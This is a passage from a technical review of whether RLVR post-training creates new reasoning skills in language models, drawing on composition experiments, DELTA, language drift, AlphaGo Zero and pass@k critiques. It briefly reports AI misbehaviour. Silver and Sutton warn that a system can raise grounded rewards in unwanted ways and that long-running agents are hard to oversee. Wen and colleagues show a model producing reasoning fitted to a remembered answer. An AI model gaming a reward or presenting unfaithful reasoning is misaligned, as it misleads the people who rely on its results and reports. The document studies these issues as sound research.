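ProRL cannot show where the new solutions came from, though. A model that solves a puzzle but formats its answer in a way the checker rejects scores zero at every k. Training could then raise its score just by teaching it the format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning to solve the puzzle. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) add in *RL Grokking Recipe* that when gains come from a large, mixed training set, it is hard to isolate how or why the model found a new strategy. They and another group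 therefore designed their own problems.

### Learning to combine invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that each change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, and func_15 puts each character in angle brackets. The model receives a function name and an input string, and must predict the output without running any code.

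Nested functions make the task harder. To find func_15(func_16("aab")), the model has to apply the inner function first. func_16 removes the repeated *a* to give "ab", and func_15 then brackets each character to give "«a»«b»". In func_16(func_15("aab")), the brackets come first and give "«a»«a»«b»". The two *a*'s are no longer adjacent, so func_16 changes nothing. A model that knows both functions still gets the wrong answer if it applies them in the wrong order or stops after one. A third function, which reverses the string, would turn the first answer into "»b«»a«".

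The pretraining data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in this experiment, must have included code that removes repeated characters, and many nested function calls. But nothing in that data could have linked the name func_16 to what the function does, so the model could not recall the answer to any of these problems. It learned the functions in a first stage of training. Yuan and colleagues gave it single-function problems with the definitions in the prompts and collected its correct solutions. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. All later prompts named the functions without defining them.

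In the second stage, they trained one copy of this model on single functions and another on compositions of two, both with reinforcement learning. They trained a third copy on compositions of two with rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method that repeatedly samples solutions from the current model and trains it on the correct ones. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

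| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The copy trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, so its failures on compositions were not due to an inability to apply the individual functions. Reinforcement learning on compositions of two functions improved accuracy on longer compositions that the model had not trained on. Accuracy on compositions of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%.

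The supervised comparison used the same two-function problems and checker. Rejection fine-tuning differs from GRPO in ignoring wrong solutions, which GRPO makes less likely, and in updating the model in a few large rounds instead of after every small batch. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found the same contrast in a model trained on chains of symbol-rewriting rules. They had pretrained the model themselves, so they knew everything it had seen, as with chess models trained only on known games. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early and then levelled off. With reinforcement learning, the model went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples.

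Yuan and colleagues also repeated the pass@k test. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the starting model and the trained model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but on harder problems it widened. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Both patterns came from the same training run, so a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide a gain on the hard ones. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion".

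To see what had changed, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the responses to three-function problems by type of error. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, none ignored it. The model solved 28% of the three-function problems, and in another 55% it followed the nesting correctly but made a mistake inside a single function.

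Another possible explanation for these figures is that the first stage, which consisted entirely of problems with one function, taught the model to treat every problem that way. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that Llama had before the experiment.

The skill did carry over to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string compositions alone, it solved 35%. Practice on single string functions raised the figure only to about 20%. A model that had learned composition but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

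### When practice at combining has to come first

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how well a model must already combine skills before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When their fine-tuning data included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the separate problems. The paper describes this as "in tension" with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

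*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on string functions. A model trained with reinforcement learning directly on compositions of four functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on compositions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens as the direct run.

The mechanics of GRPO can explain much of the disagreement. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the starting model already solved some two-function problems, so groups of 16 rollouts often contained a success to reinforce. Models that start on long chains almost never succeed, so they get almost no signal. On this reading, reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in longer chains, but only if the model sometimes solves shorter ones by itself. The results in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026),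 which reuses 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions, fit this reading. After supervised practice on compositions, reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on new compositions at several depths.

The choice of training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on the two mathematical skills in each pair. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill but still mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to training that never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation. It found that training on individual skills was not enough for combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

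### Problems with no initial success

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes families on which the starting model has no successes to reinforce. The main family is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The factory can read and remove the symbol at the front of the tape, add a symbol at the end, and send the robot to another part of the factory. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles in it, so no model could already have read a solution in this language.

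In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red (BRRR). Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of the 100 test problems, so its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000. As expected, GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit by rewarding each program for the share of test tapes it handled correctly, which lets GRPO distinguish between better and worse failures. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. This is probably because crude programs can earn a lot of partial credit. For example, a program that rejects every robot is right about every tape that lacks the sequence.

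Training succeeded with partial credit as a warm-up, followed by a return to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model passed all the tests in fewer than 1% of attempts. Then its success rate rose sharply, ending near 100% on test problems it had not practised. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for learning that appears suddenly after a long period without visible progress.

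The long plateau makes sense because the model had so few successes to learn from. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of one in 1,000, that is less than one correct program per step on average. The first successes change the model very slowly, but each one makes the next more likely. Someone who stopped this run after 400 steps would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not solve the problem.

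Two sample responses show what changed. Before training, the model already proposed a finite-state machine, a standard method that tracks how much of the sequence has been matched so far. But its factory left out a required keyword and rejected the robot at the first mismatch. Given the tape BRBRRR, it matches B and R, then reads a B instead of an R and rejects the robot, although the tape ends in BRRR. The trained model's factory treats that B as the possible start of a new match, continues with R, R and R, and accepts the robot. So the model could already produce the general method, and training taught it to apply the method correctly in an unfamiliar language. Measured by practical sampling, this is clearly expansion, but the idea behind the solution came from pretraining or earlier fine-tuning.

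The warm-up does not work on every family. In PREPEND, the factory must put symbols at the front of the tape but can add them only at the end, so it has to cycle the existing symbols round. Partial credit rose slightly, then levelled off, and no program passed all the tests.

Practice on easier families could replace the warm-up, but only if those families resembled the target. The model reached near-complete success on HAS after practising recognising repeated patterns, but stayed at a low success rate after practising comparing binary numbers, which was about as difficult. Sun and colleagues also put earlier successes back into later groups of rollouts. The jump came sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final accuracy.

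### Which kinds of transfer fail

To test how far a learned skill extends, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The six types of scene had features such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. The model sometimes solved the easiest scenes from the start, so this run needed no warm-up. Accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

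On new scenes of the same difficulty, the trained model wrote a fully correct program 70–85% of the time. The rate fell as the shapes became more complicated and the motion faster, to 50–75% at the next level of difficulty, then 15–50%, then single digits. The model did better at combining skills. For several pairs of features it had practised only separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves, it succeeded 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training.

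This last result does not fit the claim that training has to reward combination directly. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine than mathematical arguments, because a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code without any new idea. The model had also seen a lot of code in which people had done this.

The trained model failed almost completely on scenes that called for a different kind of solution. In one example, special starting conditions make the object repeat its path exactly. Sun and colleagues think such problems require discovering a new regularity, which the model had not been rewarded for on any practice problem. *OMEGA* found the same in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

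### Strange language as a sign of something new

The wording of a model's reasoning offers more indirect evidence about whether training creates new abilities. RLVR checks only the final answer, so nothing rewards the model for reasoning in ordinary language, and the text can become ungrammatical or use words in odd senses. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study when this happens in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They argue that a model's language should change little if the model can earn the reward with reasoning it already produces, but may change as a side effect if the model has to find new behaviour.

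They define the drift of a model π as its average distance from human language, over prompts x:

drift(π) = average over x of KL(human text given x ‖ π's text given x)

They prove that a model's drift from human language has no upper limit under RLVR, because the model can put almost all its probability on very unlikely reasoning and still answer correctly. Drift is limited under supervised fine-tuning because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. That theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that never gives the wrong answers people sometimes give counts as infinitely far from human language, however clearly it writes.

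The experiment used three small base models and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each model had five runs of RLVR and five of supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Before this training, the models tended to invent and solve further questions after answering, so Sullivan and Koller counted a correct answer in either the first or the last position. By this count, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 61% and reached 79% with RLVR. They estimate that about two thirds of its gain in the official score came from learning to stop. Llama-3.2-1B went from 8% to 23% and Gemma-3-1B from 3% to 12%, and they take these gains as evidence of new behaviour.

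The researchers measured how readable the reasoning was by cutting it off at ten points and asking three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from separate RLVR runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than those from separate supervised runs, so RLVR seems to have changed the reasoning differently in each run.

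If RLVR only made the base model's existing solutions more likely, their wording should stay familiar too. This holds for Qwen but not for Llama and Gemma, which suggests that training moved those two away from their base models' habits. But this is a much weaker kind of novelty than DELTA's. A model that solves a problem 8% of the time will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, and Sullivan and Koller did not test whether the base models could already solve the newly learned problems at large k. Odd wording could also express ordinary arithmetic. And because Qwen was the only model in the sharpening group, some other peculiarity of Qwen could explain the difference. Sullivan and Koller list the small models and the single dataset as limitations.

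### Whether combining old skills counts

A defender of the sharpening view can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that reinforcement learning created anything new. They can argue that the string functions came from the first stage of training, that the finite-state machine also came from earlier training, and that reinforcement learning only combined parts the model already had.

Yuan and colleagues reply that combining abilities is itself a skill. They define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They cite the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 theory that people acquire skills by combining ones they already have and then making the combination automatic. Their experiment gives some support to this view. The model that was 90% accurate on single functions could not combine them. The model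 that learned to combine functions could also do so with functions it had never been trained to combine, so it had learned something more general than a list of combinations.

A model that learned a general rule for combining functions could solve many new problems, since even 25 functions make nearly ten million different chains of five. But the trained model's accuracy fell by roughly half with each added function, from 64% to 27% to about 15%, and with eight functions it solved only 1% or 2% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. The structure of a problem matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to Countdown as trees of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model in that study could handle more numbers and tree shapes it had not seen in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees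 first, and remained unreliable on trees with most of the calculation in the right-hand branch, even when they were no deeper than others it could solve.

The reply also relies on earlier training to supply the parts. Yuan and colleagues think that discovering complex parts by random trial would be too inefficient, though they do not claim that a model must have the parts before reinforcement learning begins. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach parts and combinations together. In a blog post about the experiment, they point out that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned both from scratch, without human examples, and went on to beat human experts.

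## The view that self-evolution needs self-play and search, as in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself, and reached superhuman strength within three days. Some researchers think AI systems could improve at reasoning in the same open-ended way, but only if their training were more like AlphaGo Zero's. Its search kept finding better moves than its neural network would have chosen, so the network always had something to learn. Because it played itself, its opponent improved at the same rate. Ordinary RLVR has no search and no opponent, so on this view its gains end once the model can reliably solve the problems people supply.

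### How AlphaGo Zero improved from random play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs learned first from human experts' games and then from self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) instead started with a network of random weights and gave it no human games.

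For any position, the network produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At first both outputs are meaningless. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses them to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the way there. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest

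Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a high P and for moves the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 95% and B 5%. With c set to 1 and simulations through A averaging 0.10, the search tries A 30 times before it first tries B. If simulations through B then average 0.30, the search switches to B, and about 88% of the 1,600 simulations go through it. The search has found a better move than the one the network preferred, before the outcome of the game is known.

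For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random in proportion to its visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it always plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move may get a try. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

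loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

where π is the probability of each move according to the search. The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, so in the example it would raise B from 5% towards 88%, even if the player who chose B went on to lose. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network a better target. Because the program plays both sides, its opponent improves too. As a safeguard, a new version of the network took over the production of games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

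The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. That version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

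| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

Without search, the fully trained network rated 2,130 points lower than the complete program (bottom row), which by the usual Elo formula means it would win about one game in 200,000 against it.

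Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

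### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and DeepSeek's R1-Zero run learned from similar numbers of attempts, 4.9 million games and about 5.3 million rollouts. But AlphaGo Zero learned far more from each attempt. GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero, reduces a rollout to one number and applies it to every token, while AlphaGo Zero had a separate target for every position, computed from 1,600 simulations. If a game lasts 150 moves, the three-day run involved more than a trillion simulations. With GRPO, if a language model gives a good step a probability of 5%, training makes that step more likely only after the model happens to sample it and then finishes the whole solution correctly.

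Search worked in Go partly because the program had the exact rules. Silver and colleagues gave it the legal moves in each position, the position that results from each move, the scoring of finished games, and the board's grid and symmetries. They say their method applies most directly to games in which two opponents compete and both see everything. Looking ahead is also possible in text, since a model can return to any point in a response and continue differently, as Karan and Du's power sampling does. But unfinished solutions are hard to judge. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to evaluate positions from millions of finished games on the same board, whereas a half-written proof may belong to a problem that the model has met only once or twice. GRPO also has no value network to make such judgments.

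A language model has far more choices at each step than a Go player. A Go position allows at most 362 moves, including a pass, so 1,600 simulations are enough to try each one several times. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same number of simulations would cover fewer than 2% of them. Most possible next tokens would also make no sense, whereas any sequence of legal moves is a valid game of Go, even if a bad one.

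This also explains why AlphaGo Zero could start from random play. A game between two players who move at random still has a winner and a loser, so even the first game contains information about which positions are better. A mathematics verifier gives a result as definite as a Go score, but random tokens would almost never pass it.

Self-play also kept AlphaGo Zero's games at the right difficulty. A player wins about half its games against an equal opponent, and such mixed results are the most informative. In RLVR, the problems stay the same while the model improves, so people have to keep finding new ones of suitable difficulty. Some researchers have language models invent the problems themselves, which is the nearest equivalent to an improving opponent.

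Finally, starting a new game takes almost no effort. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that being able to repeat a task easily matters as much as being able to check the result. GRPO, for example, needs repetition because it compares several attempts at the same prompt. Mathematics problems and programming tasks with tests allow this. A negotiation or a drug trial can have an equally clear outcome, but nobody can run it 16 times from the same starting point.

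### How pretraining helps and confines

Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the size of the space of possible texts, which makes pretraining necessary. They call the pretrained model's prior, meaning the responses it initially tends to produce, a "double-edged sword". The prior makes sensible and sometimes successful responses likely, but it also limits exploration. Most responses that depart from it are nonsense and fail, so training makes such departures rarer and reinforces the familiar responses that succeed. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration methods and tasks in which a model can revise its work over several turns in response to feedback. Starting from a distilled model could also help for a time, because it would have a better prior.

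AlphaGo's history suggests that starting from human data need not hold a program back for long. AlphaGo Master used the same network design, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it learned from human games first, and it still became far stronger than any human. It was rated 327 points below AlphaGo Zero, but the human games may not explain that gap, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board. If RLVR leaves a model little more capable than pretraining made it, the lack of search and of an opponent may matter more than the pretraining.

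However, AlphaGo Zero could test unusual ideas much more easily than a language model can in ordinary RLVR. Noise in its search could lead it to examine an unlikely move, and the search could reject the move before the program played it. The language model has to sample an unlikely token and finish the response before the verifier scores it.

### The argument for an era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) extends the lesson of AlphaGo Zero to AI in general. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people has made language models broadly competent but is unlikely to make them superhuman at many important tasks. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model, and human data cannot contain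 discoveries that people have not yet made. Further progress needs data that improves as the system does, which Silver and Sutton think will come from the system's interaction with an environment. A static procedure for generating synthetic data will not provide it, because an improving system soon outgrows the procedure.

They expect future systems to learn continuously over months or years, whereas today's language models typically carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. The future systems would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as dialogue. They might also reason in forms more efficient than human language, and plan by predicting how their actions would affect the world.

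The rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of an action. A person's report that a cake tasted good is a grounded reward, but an expert's approval of the recipe is not, because the expert judges it before anyone has tasted the cake. Silver and Sutton think that relying on such advance judgments usually limits performance, because a system cannot discover strategies whose value the judge fails to see. Users would still set the goals. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the system would adjust that combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human data could thus guide a large amount of independent learning.

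RLVR fits this view only partly. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a success for self-generated data, but they also warn that a model trained to match experts' answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. A model trained on answers from a thousand years ago might have explained physical problems in religious terms. The risk is small for competition problems whose answers anyone can verify, but greater in fields such as medicine, where a reference answer may only reflect current opinion.

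Silver and Sutton's essay is a forecast, and its strongest evidence comes from games and formal mathematics. They acknowledge that the game-playing systems never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems. For those problems they propose grounded rewards, such as profit or exam results, but a system can raise these measures in ways nobody wanted, which is much harder to do with the score of a Go game. They rely on human feedback to correct a bad reward and accept that this isn't guaranteed to work. They also warn that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they think the time it takes to learn from the physical world may slow self-improvement, since a drug trial takes time however quickly an AI designs the drug.

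### Silver's company and Sutton's objection to synthetic data

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and launched a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as an agent that learns endlessly from the consequences of its actions, with no pretraining and no imitation. This plan is more radical than the 2025 essay, which did not rule out starting from human data. In a talk reported by Physics World (2025), Silver said he wanted more than human data because supplying what people already know does not explain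 how AI can learn to solve problems for itself.

Huang and Lin support the bet with AlphaGo Zero, writing that removing human data and learning purely through self-play raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on identical training data, two of the improvements each added about 600 points. AlphaGo Master, which had the improved design but learned from human games, reached 4,858. Removing human data therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the increase. AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary in Go, but that doesn't mean they were holding the program back.

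Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and objects to synthetic data more broadly than in his essay with Silver. The objection in that essay was that static procedures for producing synthetic data cannot keep up with an improving system. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out*, Sutton calls any simulation "microscopic" compared with the world, and says that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds.

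Sutton may disagree with Silver's company here. Huang and Lin write that the company's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", and Sutton's objection applies if that world is a simulation. The objection matters little in Go or formal mathematics, where a computer can reproduce the rules exactly. It matters more for tasks that depend on people, markets or physical experiments, because a system may learn things that are true only in the simulation.

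### Why language reasoning still starts from pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reply that for language reasoning, learning from experience alone is "not yet practical". Like Yue and colleagues, they point to the enormous number of possible actions and to how rarely a model with random weights would be rewarded. They think the useful questions are how good the pretrained model has to be and how developers should divide computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

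Their reply is a strong objection to starting from nothing in language, but it does not apply to adding search or self-play to a pretrained model, which is closer to how AlphaGo Master learned. It also does not rule out that an agent could start in a simpler environment, where random behaviour sometimes earns a reward, and learn language later. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's ambition in roughly this way, as a progression from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs.

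### A language model trained on Go

Because self-play succeeded in Go, the game seems a good test of what ordinary RLVR can do. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to choose Go moves and explain them. The resulting model, LoGos, takes a game as a list of moves, reasons in ordinary language, and then gives its next move and an estimated chance of winning.

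Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 10 million positions with analysis by KataGo, a strong Go program that itself learned through self-play. They added 100,000 human comments on games, along with worked reasoning from mathematics and programming. They then applied GRPO, with a reward based on KataGo's ten best moves in each position. KataGo's top-ranked move earned up to 1, and a correctly formatted answer outside the top ten earned 0.1.

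The main test has 1,000 positions, and an answer counts as correct if it is among the candidate moves KataGo lists. The score therefore measures agreement with KataGo on single moves, not games won. The larger LoGos model scored 88.6%. A version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%, and one that imitates beginners scored 67.4%. The best general language model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%.

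Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a level comparable to human professionals. But it beat a model that imitates top players by only eight positions out of 1,000, which is too few to show that it is better. The test is also lenient, since even a model that imitates beginners passes two thirds of the time, and a single serious mistake can lose a game after a hundred good moves. In one game against another Go program, LoGos was well ahead for 160 moves and then lost after several errors in the next 40. Ma and colleagues did check the score against actual play, and in a tournament among models of varying strength it had a correlation of 0.92 with their Elo ratings. This suggests that the score separates weak players from strong ones, but not that it is precise enough to rank the best.

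Without the KataGo training, reinforcement learning achieved much less. Ma and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen's instruction-following models and to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both improved, but neither reached the beginner's 67.4%, and the distilled models levelled off lower than the instruction-following models despite their training in long reasoning. This fits the argument that a model's initial behaviour limits what RLVR can find.

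AlphaGo Zero began with even less knowledge of Go and became superhuman, so the game cannot explain the failure. The training differed in almost every other respect. The language models answered questions about fixed positions instead of playing games to win, and they had no search to improve their moves. They also learned from far fewer positions and had to work out the board from a list of moves. LoGos became less accurate as games grew longer, until Ma and colleagues added the current board to the prompt as a grid of numbers.

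Using KataGo to judge moves also limits how far this method can go. A move outside KataGo's top ten earns almost no reward, even if it is the best on the board, so training doesn't encourage LoGos to find moves that KataGo would miss. AlphaGo Zero had no such judge, because the rules alone determined the winner of each game.

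## Whether many-sample success rates measure what a model can do

Researchers have mostly tested whether RLVR teaches a language model anything new by comparing its pass@k before and after training. At large k, the base model often does as well or better, which supporters of the sharpening view take as evidence that training added nothing. This inference can fail because pass@k counts a correct answer however the model reached it, and because it is averaged over problems, so losses on some can outweigh gains on others.

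### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach correct answers by faulty reasoning. One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about colouring the corners of an octagon red or blue. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, splits the problem into cases and counts 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings in three of them. The right numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer is correct. Because the errors cancel exactly, it seems more likely that the model had seen the answer in pretraining and produced working to fit it than that it was lucky.

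Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if its final answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are both correct. If D of G samples meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K uses the usual Pass@K formula but counts only the samples that have both a correct answer and sound reasoning. Suppose 4 of 256 samples have the right answer but only one of them has sound reasoning. Pass@64 for that problem is 69%, and CoT-Pass@64 is 25%.

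Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, its RLVR-trained version. Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek check the reasoning in each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model finds sound solutions within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

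The judge is the weak part of this evidence. Its instructions count missing steps as errors, so it may reject a terse solution with the right idea. It may also approve a flawed one, and at K = 1,024 a single wrong approval can make a problem count as solved. Repeating the check helps only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake each time. The comparison also covers only one trained model.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read rare correct solutions themselves and found sound arguments about equally often in base and trained models. To select the AIME problems for that check, they asked a 7-billion-parameter base model to answer without reasoning, and removed the 12 of 30 problems it occasionally got right. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. For mathematics problems with diagrams, both models had at least one sound argument for 7 of the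 8 hardest problems checked. Human readers are more reliable judges than a small model, but they checked only a few dozen problems, and for a different pair of models.

Guesswork can hardly explain the crossing that Yue and colleagues found in programming, but the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, another RLVR-trained model, whose developers reported a lasting lead over its starting model on a later version of LiveCodeBench. Lucky or remembered answers probably inflate base models' scores on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000, but they cannot explain every crossing.

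Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%. The average reward is then 0.26, and GRPO gives sound rollouts an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning without checking it. The argument holds only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning, which Wen and colleagues admit may not always be true. It also doesn't establish whether the sound solutions are new to the model, because training would favour them in the same way if the base model already produced them. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on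 flawed reasoning.

### Gains that a falling average can hide

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate a case where a trained model solves four new problems while its pass@256 falls from 85% to 79%.

| How often the base model succeeds | Problems | Base model solves within 256 attempts | Trained model solves within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rarely | 25 | 25 | 15 |
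| Never in 256 attempts | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 79 |

Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for this pattern in a real training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 test problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By the end, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Overall, it solved 114 fewer problems than the base model, a drop of 11.7 percentage points.

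Some of these gains must be noise. In 21 of the 38, the model produced only one correct sample after training. If the success rate hadn't changed, a single success would be equally likely to occur before or after training, so those 21 are weak evidence. There would be only a 3% chance of five successes all occurring after training, but just three of the 38 problems had at least five. The losses are noisy too, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so noise cannot explain the net fall.

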